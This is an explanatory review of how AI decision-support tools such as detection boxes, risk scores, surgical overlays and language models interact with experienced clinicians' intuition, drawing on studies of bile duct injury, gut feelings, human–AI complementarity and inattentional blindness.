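# AI Decision Support and the Intuition of Experienced Clinicians

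## What clinical intuition is and when it can be trusted

Clinical intuition is judgment that a clinician cannot yet explain. An experienced doctor or nurse gets an impression, often an uneasy one, that something about a patient does not fit, and acts on it before being able to say what prompted it. Such an impression is an intuitive signal. Clinicians who have these signals now also use AI tools that mark suspicious spots on scans, estimate a patient's risk and draw guidance on the surgeon's screen.

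In keyhole removal of the gallbladder (laparoscopic cholecystectomy), the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, a short side tube that drains the gallbladder, without cutting the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the gut. In some patients the main duct lies so close to the gallbladder that it looks like the side tube. *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 operations in which the surgeon injured a bile duct, 22 of which were on videotape. On eight tapes the upper part of the main duct came into view during the dissection. Four of the surgeons noticed a tube attached to the gallbladder where none belonged and worked out that something had gone wrong. The other four did not see it, and Way and colleagues found nothing on the tapes to explain the difference.

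What made four surgeons look twice, and how does software that colours in the anatomy on the same screen affect that second look? The answers bear on whether a surgeon with an AI tool judges better than the surgeon or the tool would alone.

### How a hunch forms

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose quick judgments turn out well, while Kahneman had studied how intuition misleads. Both accept a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this account, a nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing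 as anyone who sees that a friend looks tired.

In Klein's own model, recognition-primed decision, experts are fast because they recognize the situation, but they then check their plan deliberately. The model came out of a 1986 study of fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan under time pressure. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare only two options. The plan came to mind because the fire resembled others the commander had known over more than a decade. He then imagined carrying it out, used it if it held up, and fixed it if it had a flaw. He turned to the next most plausible plan only if he couldn't fix the first.

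People often cannot explain these signals, but the signals can still be informative. In a 1993 study described by Kahneman and Klein, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter worked with nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests turned positive. The nurses could not at first say how, but interviews about specific incidents brought out a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall later helped turn the cues into a training programme for new nurses.

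### Two conditions for trusting it

Kahneman and Klein agreed that recognition works only under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

When these conditions are not met, people still have hunches, and the hunches feel the same as reliable ones. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it tends to reflect how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was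 spreading the disease he predicted.

Members of a profession can also be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Whether to trust a surgeon's intuition therefore depends on the task. Three tasks show how much the answer can vary.

Dissecting around the gallbladder should mostly build good intuition, because the tissue offers real cues and the surgeon sees within seconds whether a plane opens cleanly or bleeds. But feedback is poor on bile duct injury, where the stakes are highest. Way and colleagues put the injury at about one in 1,000 operations, so a surgeon has few chances to learn from it. In 75% of their cases, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Hugh (2008), in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury*, adds that surgeons also frequently miss it in the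 first days afterwards. Way and colleagues traced 97% of the injuries to a visual illusion and 3% to faulty technique. Surgeons who remembered mostly ordinary gallbladders misread an unusual one as ordinary.

Those cases also show how much a hunch can matter when a surgeon uses a tool. Surgeons can check the ducts with a cholangiogram, an X-ray taken after injecting dye. Routine cholangiograms showed the injury in 43 operations, but surgeons read them correctly in only nine. When surgeons ordered the X-ray because they suspected a problem, it led to the right diagnosis in 17 of 18 cases. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't clean, since a surgeon who already suspects trouble has probably seen something fairly obvious.

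Reading mammograms meets only some of the conditions for developing reliable intuition. The cues are real and the image doesn't change, which helps radiologists build expertise, but the feedback is uneven. A biopsy can show fairly soon whether a woman recalled for more tests has cancer, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may not learn of it for a year or more, if ever, because it may be found at another clinic. Radiologists are therefore likely to become good at sensing that a patch of tissue looks odd, but to have a much weaker sense of what they tend to miss. Services can correct some of this by sending results back to the original reader.

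Predicting a complication weeks ahead meets neither condition well. The outcome depends on the operation, the patient, the ward and luck, and by the time a complication appears, the surgeon has treated many other patients and could explain it in many ways. Intuition should therefore be weak here, though this does not establish how surgeons compare with risk calculators. A psychotherapy study, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, fits this expectation. Therapists predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves and were right 63% of the time, against 49% for assuming that everyone would stop and 67% for a machine-learning model, which was not significantly better than the therapists. The therapists' confidence was not detectably related to their accuracy, and neither improved detectably as they treated more patients.

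Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing clinical and mechanical prediction. The formula was more accurate in about half, the two did about equally well in nearly all the rest, and the clinicians were more accurate in eight. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to most of the tasks being noisy. Where cues are weak, a formula detects faint regularities and applies them consistently, while people don't. They add that software also outperforms people in highly predictable settings, where people occasionally lose attention.

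### When surgeons slow down

The most direct evidence on intuitive signals in surgery comes from Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon in Toronto. *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010) examined the switch from automatic to effortful work. The researchers interviewed 28 surgeons in various specialties at four academic hospitals and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons for 147 hours over 29 operations.

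In the most extreme form of slowing down, the surgeon stops. Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) recounts from the paper that a surgeon in doubt might go back to the patient's scans or ask a colleague for help. In milder forms, a surgeon may clear away distractions or drop out of the conversation in the room. The mildest, "fine-tuning", is a small shift of attention while the work continues, and the hands may not slow at all. Most of the surgeons disliked the idea that they ever run on autopilot, and said they keep up a background watch even in routine stretches. They did recognise "drifting", though, in which a surgeon fails to make the switch when the situation calls for it. Moulton and colleagues link drifting to errors and near misses.

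A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), found that surgeons plan some of the moments when they slow down before the operation, because they know that tying the upper thyroid vessels is delicate, for example, or have seen something abnormal on the patient's scan. At other times they slow down in response to a surprise, such as a tumour that turns out to be stuck to its surroundings. Fatigue and confidence both influence whether they slow down. A distracting tool would probably not prevent planned slowing, since the surgeon already expects it, but slowing in response to a surprise depends on someone noticing the surprise.

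*The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* reports on radiologists who slowed down mostly for unplanned reasons, such as seeing something unexpected in the image or not finding something they had expected. Software can't easily help with a missing feature, because there is nothing on the screen to put a box around.

Moulton's surgeons had reputations for good judgment, so the studies can't show whether ordinary surgeons slow down as reliably. Experts also differ in where they slow down. In *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, St-Martin (2014) showed edited videos of six gallbladder operations to ten surgeons, who had each done more than 250 such operations, and asked them to think aloud. Some moments worried nearly all the surgeons, but many worried only some of them. Part of this disagreement may come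 from the artificial task of watching a video instead of operating. Still, there may be no agreed list of moments when a good surgeon should feel uneasy, and so no simple standard for evaluating a tool.

Experience changes what surgeons see. Dominguez, Flach and colleagues (1996), in *Using Videotaped Cases to Elicit Perceptual Expertise in Laparoscopic Surgery*, found that staff surgeons noticed meaningful cues in a video more often than residents did, and less often decided to switch from keyhole to open surgery. All the surgeons, to varying extents, described monitoring whether events had moved outside a personal comfort boundary.

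Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011), in *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, asked 24 consultant surgeons to recall a case and its key decision. The surgeons made that decision rapidly and intuitively in 46% of cases, and by deliberately comparing courses of action in 50%. Which method they used was unrelated to perceived time pressure or to whether the operation was an emergency. The percentages are rough, because they come from memories of 24 decisions and people don't report their own thinking reliably. Still, the finding on time pressure counts against the idea that surgeons use intuition only when they have no time to compare options.

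### How often gut feelings are right

Researchers have measured the accuracy of hunches mainly in general practice and on hospital wards, not in the operating room. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, followed 3,890 children who came to primary care in Flanders. Doctors judged 3,369 of them not severely ill on clinical assessment, but six of those later went into hospital with a serious infection. In this group, a doctor's feeling that something was wrong had a likelihood ratio of 25.5, meaning that it multiplied the odds of serious illness by about 25 (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82). Acting on the feeling could have caught two of the six, with 44 false alarms. The risk was therefore roughly one in 560 across the group and one in 23 among children whose doctors had the feeling. That is a very strong signal,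 but the estimate rests on the two children it correctly identified.

The feeling was associated with drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss, convulsions and the child not laughing. The strongest contextual factor was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, a larger English study of 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, is less encouraging. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital, but after adjustment for other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child came back. The feeling may have been worthless. It may instead have reflected signs such as pallor and fast breathing, and so added little once the analysis accounted for them. The extra treatment may also have prevented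 some of the deterioration that clinicians expected. The study can't separate these explanations.

In adults, doctors' gut feelings seem to add diagnostic information. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, had 155 Spanish general practitioners record their gut feelings about 1,487 patients. The doctors felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations. Within two months, 12% of the patients who had prompted alarm had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease, against about 2.5% of the rest. The doctors had felt alarm in 59% of the serious cases. Adjusting for age, cancer-associated symptoms and features of the visit barely weakened the link between alarm and serious disease.

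*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times higher when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling. The size of the effect varied a good deal between the studies, but all four found a positive association.

On the wards, nurses' worry is an even better predictor of deterioration. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses at the Mayo Clinic score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. Independent reviewers confirmed 77% of the 492 deteriorations that nurses flagged. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within a day, and a score of 4 alone had a ratio of 40.4. However, a worried nurse calls a doctor, and the call can itself lead to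 the transfer. The study design also can't separate intuition from analysis of the vital signs. Still, nurse worry is often a formal criterion for calling for help when other markers look normal, as Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Nurses Worry*.

In most of these settings, intuition is more accurate in experienced clinicians, as the two conditions imply. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the alarms from Mayo nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those from newer nurses. In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues include, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling had cancer when the doctor had over 15 years' experience, compared with 26% when the doctor had less. Among feverish children, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that gut feeling was of limited use, especially when it came from residents.

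Most gut alarms in general practice are false, then, but they are still worth having because the right response usually takes little time or effort, such as another look, a blood test or a phone call the next day. A surgeon who pauses over a duct that turns out to be normal may lose only thirty seconds. Trusting a gut alarm here means taking it seriously enough to stop and check, which requires it to be far less reliable than assuming it is correct would.

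### The tools, and three ways to lose a signal

AI tools enter the path from cue to decision at different points. Five types matter for what follows.

- Computer-aided detection (CADe) puts a box or outline around a suspicious spot on a medical image, such as a mammogram, or on the live video of a colonoscopy.
- Risk scores turn the data in a patient's record into a probability, for instance that a patient on the ward will deteriorate.
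- Treatment recommendations propose a next step. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), on sepsis care, found that in straightforward decisions clinicians valued such information only when it reinforced guidelines they already trusted.
- Overlays draw on the surgeon's live view, colouring a zone as safe or dangerous or suggesting where to cut.
- Language models answer questions in ordinary prose, and can suggest a diagnosis along with an argument for it.

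Any of these can add a cue the clinician would have missed, but it can also mask a signal in three ways.

One possibility is that the clinician never notices the cue. When AI highlights part of an image in colour, for example, the clinician may miss an odd tube at the edge. Surgical technology caused a similar problem long before AI. Way and colleagues suspect that keyhole surgery made the classic bile duct injury more common mainly because surgeons could no longer feel the tissue.

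In another, the hunch arises and the clinician overrules it because the machine's output contradicts it. Accepting a machine's output too readily is known as automation bias, but people also set hunches aside when no machine is involved. Some of the general practitioners in Friedemann Smith and colleagues' review left gut feelings out of their referral letters. Others described specialists who, for lack of clinical evidence, turned down referrals of patients who later proved to have cancer. Overruling a hunch is not always a mistake. In the Flemish study, it would have been harmless for 44 of the 46 children who prompted the feeling.

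In the last form, which is slower, the skill behind the signal fades in a clinician who once had it (deskilling), or never develops in a trainee who had the tool from the start (never-skilling). Kahneman and Klein's second condition explains why this could happen. Recognition needs practice and feedback, and clinicians get less practice when a tool makes the judgment first. This form is also the hardest to catch, because it leaves no trace in any single case. The clinician has no unease to overlook or overrule.

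## When a clinician and an AI together beat either one alone

Hiding a hunch does harm only if the hunch would have improved the decision, so the cost of masking depends on how much a clinician's judgment adds to what the tool already provides. In the best case the two achieve complementarity, which means that clinician and AI together judge better than whichever of them is better alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, put this in terms of loss, a measure of how far a set of judgments falls from the truth. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if

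*the team's loss < the smaller of the clinician's loss and the AI's loss*

Many studies test for augmentation, an easier standard that requires only that the clinician do better with the tool than without it. Suppose a radiologist reads 75% of scans correctly, an AI 90%, and the radiologist with the AI 85%. The AI has augmented the radiologist, but patients would have been better off with the AI alone.

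A clinician and an AI can only do better together than either would alone if the clinician has information the AI lacks or reads the same information differently. For example, a surgeon can feel that a tissue is stiff, and a family doctor can hear that a mother is frightened. If the model already uses everything the clinician knows, and uses it well, the clinician has nothing to add. The clinician must also give their own intuition and the AI's output the right weight, which is hard without knowing exactly how reliable each one is.

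### A warning and a hunch

Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of a complication, or odds of 1 to 9. An AI warning triples the odds to 3 to 9, a risk of 25%. The surgeon also feels uneasy about the patient, which triples the odds again to 9 to 9, a risk of 50%.

That multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent, meaning that among patients with the same outcome, those with a warning are no more likely than the others to make the surgeon uneasy. This could be roughly true if the AI uses blood results and the surgeon is reacting to how the tissue feels. But if both are responding to the same inflammation on the screen, the surgeon's unease adds no information and the risk is still 25%. A surgeon who treats it as separate confirmation would put the risk at 50%.

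Now suppose the tool masks the surgeon's hunch, leaving the surgeon with an estimate of 25%. If the hunch was independent of the warning, the true probability is 50%, so the estimate is too low. If the hunch rested on the same cue as the warning, 25% is correct and masking the hunch does no harm. Masking it even helps a surgeon who would otherwise have counted the cue twice.

When an AI tool masks a surgeon's independent hunches, the surgeon loses the ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones among those with an AI warning. Suppose unease arises in 60% of patients who go on to have the complication and 20% of those who don't, which gives it the factor of three. Among patients with an AI warning, the surgeon would then feel uneasy about 30%, and half of those would have the complication, compared with about 14% of the rest. A surgeon whose hunches are masked would put the risk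 at 25% for all of them. That estimate is correct on average, so an audit of the surgeon's estimates would find nothing wrong.

Whether this changes anyone's care depends on the level of risk at which the surgeon acts. A surgeon who calls a colleague whenever the risk exceeds 40% now calls for none of these patients, including those with a 50% chance of a complication. A surgeon who calls above 20% calls for all of them, though most don't need it. At a threshold of 60% or 10%, losing the hunch makes no difference.

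### New information minus the cost of misusing it

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove a general version of this accounting. They compare a person's loss alone with the same person's loss after seeing the AI's output, and show that

*benefit of AI advice = value of the AI's new information − behavioural penalty*

The first term is the most an ideal user, who knows how reliable both sources are and how far they overlap, could gain by adding the AI's output to what they already know. The penalty is the distance between the ideal user's decision and the real person's. The identity holds for common measures of error such as squared error. If the penalty exceeds the value of the new information, the advice makes the person's decisions worse, even if the AI is accurate.

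An AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to a clinician's judgment. In Amin and colleagues' example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which is too low to start most treatments, but a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1%. By contrast, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert can be excellent and still add almost nothing.

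To see when each term wins, Amin and colleagues model the clinician and the AI as drawing on a common pool of cues. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the clinician already has. Their clinician makes one mistake, correlation neglect, which is the double counting in the odds example. Four regimes follow:

- Augmentation: advice improves the clinician's decisions. If overlap is below one half, this happens however weak the AI is.
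- Impairment: advice makes the clinician worse. This happens when overlap is above one half and the AI is weak, because it adds too little to make up for the double counting.
- Complementarity: the AI is strong enough to help but not yet strong enough to do better by itself.
- Automation: the AI does best alone, because the clinician's double counting now costs more than the clinician's own cues are worth.

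A clinician and an AI together sometimes beat either one alone only within a narrow range of AI precision. For a clinician whose own information is as precise as the background statistics on such patients, the range depends on how many of the AI's cues the clinician already has. If the clinician has two-thirds of them, then by the formulas the pair does best when the AI is between about 0.67 and 1.1 times as precise as the clinician. If the clinician has 45%, the pair does best with any AI up to about 1.5 times as precise. If the clinician has more than 75%, the pair never does best, and the best choice switches from the clinician alone to the AI alone as the AI becomes more precise.

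In this framework, a stronger AI collects more cues from the same pool, so the share that overlaps with the clinician's stays about the same until the AI gets a new kind of data or the clinician starts attending to different things.

An overruled hunch fits the behavioural penalty because the surgeon had the information but gave it too little weight. With an unnoticed cue or a faded skill, the surgeon never gets the information. The general identity can still capture this loss if the baseline is what the surgeon would have noticed unaided. But the thresholds above assume that the tool leaves the clinician's own information intact, so for a tool that hides independent signals, the window is narrower than the formulas give.

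### Who wins the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, reach a simpler condition without assuming anything about how people combine evidence. If the final decision always keeps an answer on which the clinician and AI agree, only their disagreements affect whether the team does better than either alone. The team beats the AI if the clinician is right more often than wrong when overruling it, and beats the clinician if the AI is right more often than wrong when the clinician gives way. Both conditions must hold for the team to beat both.

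This was checked on seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table gives the number of times clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Overruled the AI and were right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
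| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

The team beat both partners in the last three tasks, where the clinicians alone were better than the AI. In the other four, the clinicians lost the AI's advantage mostly by deferring too little. On the knee scans, they kept a wrong diagnosis against a correct AI 238 times and gave up a right one only 21 times, and the other three tasks have the same pattern. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, fit poorly with their own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

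When the clinician was right and the AI wrong, clinicians abandoned the right answer in 9% of cases on the knee scans and 36% on the colorectal videos. Yet on the colorectal videos, clinicians and the AI together still did better than either alone. Complementarity therefore doesn't prove that a tool leaves good hunches alone, because the AI can correct more wrong judgments than the number of right ones it leads clinicians to abandon.

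Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and all of them asked clinicians to commit to an answer first, which may have made them more stubborn than they would be in practice. The spinal study had only seven orthopaedic surgeons. Its nine-point gain came partly from the surgeons taking a second look. In 10 cases they reached the right answer after both they and the AI had been wrong, though in 16 they dropped an answer that both had got right.

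### What experiments find on average

The same split appears well beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap in standard deviations. On average, people with AI showed augmentation, doing better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but not complementarity, because they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

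People and AI working together beat either one alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. In one set of experiments that all used the same design, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

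Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI systems than today's, and their results varied widely. An update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and almost entirely new studies. The pattern is the same, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

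People in these experiments also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions where participants learned the right answers. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials without practice. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better than that partner (g = 0.3), though the interval includes zero.

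No experiment in the set varied feedback deliberately, so the difference could have other causes. Still, we would expect it if, as Kahneman and Klein argue, skill needs quick, clear feedback. Knowing when to overrule an AI is presumably a skill, and few clinicians get to practise it and find out whether they were right.

### Radiologists who count the X-ray twice

The experiment closest to the odds example is in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). It had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study counted the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer, so accuracy here means agreement with those specialists.

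The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.85, meaning that it would rank a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have reached 0.88. This modest gain shows that the radiologists' judgment added information that the AI's lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists' estimates more accurate on average, although the radiologists clearly moved towards those predictions. The clinical history, which the AI never used, brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' answer. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

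Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, 0.26 where an ideal user would give it 1, while giving their own a weight of 0.88. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. The second error causes the harm, since a person who only underweights the AI's evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

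A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their own information and the AI's can change their judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist has seen a shadow and thinks disease is likely, and the AI puts the chance of disease at 30%, which is above the average patient's risk. If the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account, the radiologist should become less sure. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would instead treat the 30% as support. The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

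A surgeon who used these weights in the odds example would estimate the risk at about 34%, whether or not the AI's warning and the surgeon's unease came from the same cue. The risk is 50% if the two are independent and 25% if they share a cue, so this surgeon needs to know what the warning was based on more than how accurate the AI is overall.

### Language models and written cases

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of physicians runs from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one isn't.

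The physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of these explanations. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models are much stronger. They score higher alone, but physicians may not use them any differently.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, another randomised trial, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that physicians' accuracy on radiology cases depended on the format in which GPT-4 explained its answer.

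None of these studies can show how useful a bedside hunch is, because the physicians never met a patient. The physician and the model worked from the same written case, and whoever wrote it had already decided which details mattered. In the Bayesian framework, this design pushes overlap close to its maximum.

### What a surgeon's hunch adds to a risk calculator

According to Medical Xpress' *Understanding the value of a physician's intuition when assessing risk factors* (2023), researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center texted general surgeons just before an operation and asked whether the patient's risk of complications or death was lower than average, average or higher. They compared the answers for 216 patients with the predictions of a model built on the data behind the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, known as NSQIP, using 9,182 patients from the same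 hospital.

The surgeons' intuition predicted complications with an AUC of 0.70, and senior surgeons predicted them better than residents. The calculator's AUC was 0.83 with or without the surgeons' intuition added. Gabriel Brat, the study's senior author, said that a clinician's value lies in information the calculator doesn't have. That may be true, but such information did not detectably improve the predictions in this study.

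The test was crude, since a three-way answer loses most of what a surgeon might sense and 216 patients are too few to reveal a small gain. Most of the surgeons also worked in trauma and emergency care. But the result makes sense. Much of what a surgeon knows about a patient before an operation, such as age, illnesses and blood results, is already in the record. Surgeons also have little chance to develop intuition for predicting complications.

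The NSQIP calculator lets surgeons adjust its estimate when a patient seems riskier than calculated. *Assessing the risk* (2015), a review of scoring systems for emergency abdominal surgery, noted that there was "no quantitative evidence that these adjusted risks are more accurate". The Boston result gives little reason to expect that they are.

When a surgeon makes a prediction may matter more than the surgeon's general ability to predict. *Complications in colorectal surgery* (2010) describes a study by Hartley and colleagues in which surgeons rated the expected outcome from 1 to 3 at the end of a major operation, and the rating was a good indicator of the actual outcome. By then the surgeon has handled the tissue and seen how it bled, which no preoperative calculator can include. This older evidence doesn't show that the rating would improve a modern model, but it suggests that surgeons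 have few valuable hunches for a risk score to mask before the operation, and more for a tool to mask during the dissection.

### If the AI is better alone

In the meta-analysis, adding a person made the result worse when the AI did better by itself. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a test in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not search the internet or consult colleagues, so the gap overstates the difference in practice. But AI keeps improving, and in Amin and colleagues' model the AI alone eventually outperforms the team unless people get better at using it. Insisting on a team at that point would expose patients to the clinician's mistakes.

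One option is to divide the cases between the AI and the clinician. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy for their X-rays gives some cases to the AI, others to an unassisted radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI. This policy beats using either one for every case. If missing a disease is considered harmful enough, the best policy involves a radiologist in about half the cases. In the 2026 update of the meta-analysis, teams that divided the work also did better, although that is only a correlation.

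However, this policy sorts cases by the AI's prediction alone, so it sends clinicians the cases where the AI is unsure but never those where it is confident and wrong. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer can see that he has just broken his leg. A good hunch is most valuable in such cases, and a clinician has to see the patient to have one.

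In Amin and colleagues' model, by contrast, automation does better only because people misuse the advice. Someone who combined the AI's advice perfectly with their own information would always improve on the AI alone, as long as they had any cue that it lacked. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what clinicians miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the clinician already has. It is an open question whether real clinicians can come close to this ideal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a small gain in accuracy may not justify long deliberation, constant monitoring or extensive retraining.

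Ferrario and colleagues also think complementarity is a poor target on its own. Measuring it requires knowing the right answers, so it can be used to evaluate a team afterwards but not to help a surgeon decide whom to believe at the time. A bad clinician and a bad AI can achieve it and still perform badly together. A good average can also hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse. They would count a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as whether its performance holds up after a software update.

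Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a sensible goal where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In surgery with an overlay, full automation is impossible for a more basic reason, because software that colours a duct on a screen does not perform the operation. Researchers can compare the surgeon with the AI only on narrow questions, such as whether the coloured structure is the cystic duct.

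The objection is strong when all the relevant information is in the file, as it is for many scans and preoperative risk scores. If an AI reads those better, a hospital needs a good reason to let a clinician overrule it. The objection is much weaker during an operation, when the surgeon is present anyway and has cues from the tissue that the software never receives. The most useful figure to collect there is how often surgeons are right when they overrule the overlay, which is the last column of the table.

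## How a tool can keep a cue from being noticed

A surgeon can overrule an overlay only after noticing something that disagrees with it. A tool can keep a clinician from noticing a cue, and so from forming a hunch, even when everything it displays is correct. A marker can draw the eye away from the cue, a robot can take away the sense of touch that would have detected it, and an automatic controller can correct a warning sign before anyone sees it.

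Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and many studies measured only worse performance, such as more missed cancers. The most direct experiments put something odd in plain view and asked people afterwards whether they had seen it.

### Looking without seeing

People who concentrate on one task often miss something unexpected in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

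Radiologists can also miss something in plain view when they are searching for something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on the subject, including one by Drew and colleagues in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it, so eye-tracking can't prove what a person noticed.

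An overlay can cause this blindness in two ways. First, bright colour draws the eye whether or not the viewer wants it to, and *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) adds that a mark drawn on an image also covers some of the tissue. Second, an overlay leads people to look for particular things and filter out what doesn't match. In laboratory experiments, people who tracked black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and people who tracked white shapes did the reverse. A surgeon following a coloured duct may be less likely to notice something that isn't a duct.

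In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) had 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steer a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Seventeen had the ordinary camera view, and the other 15 had an augmented-reality view with the outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves drawn on it. Without telling the participants, the researchers had planted a screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus. The group with outlines navigated more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either object, compared with 12 of the 17 with the ordinary view.

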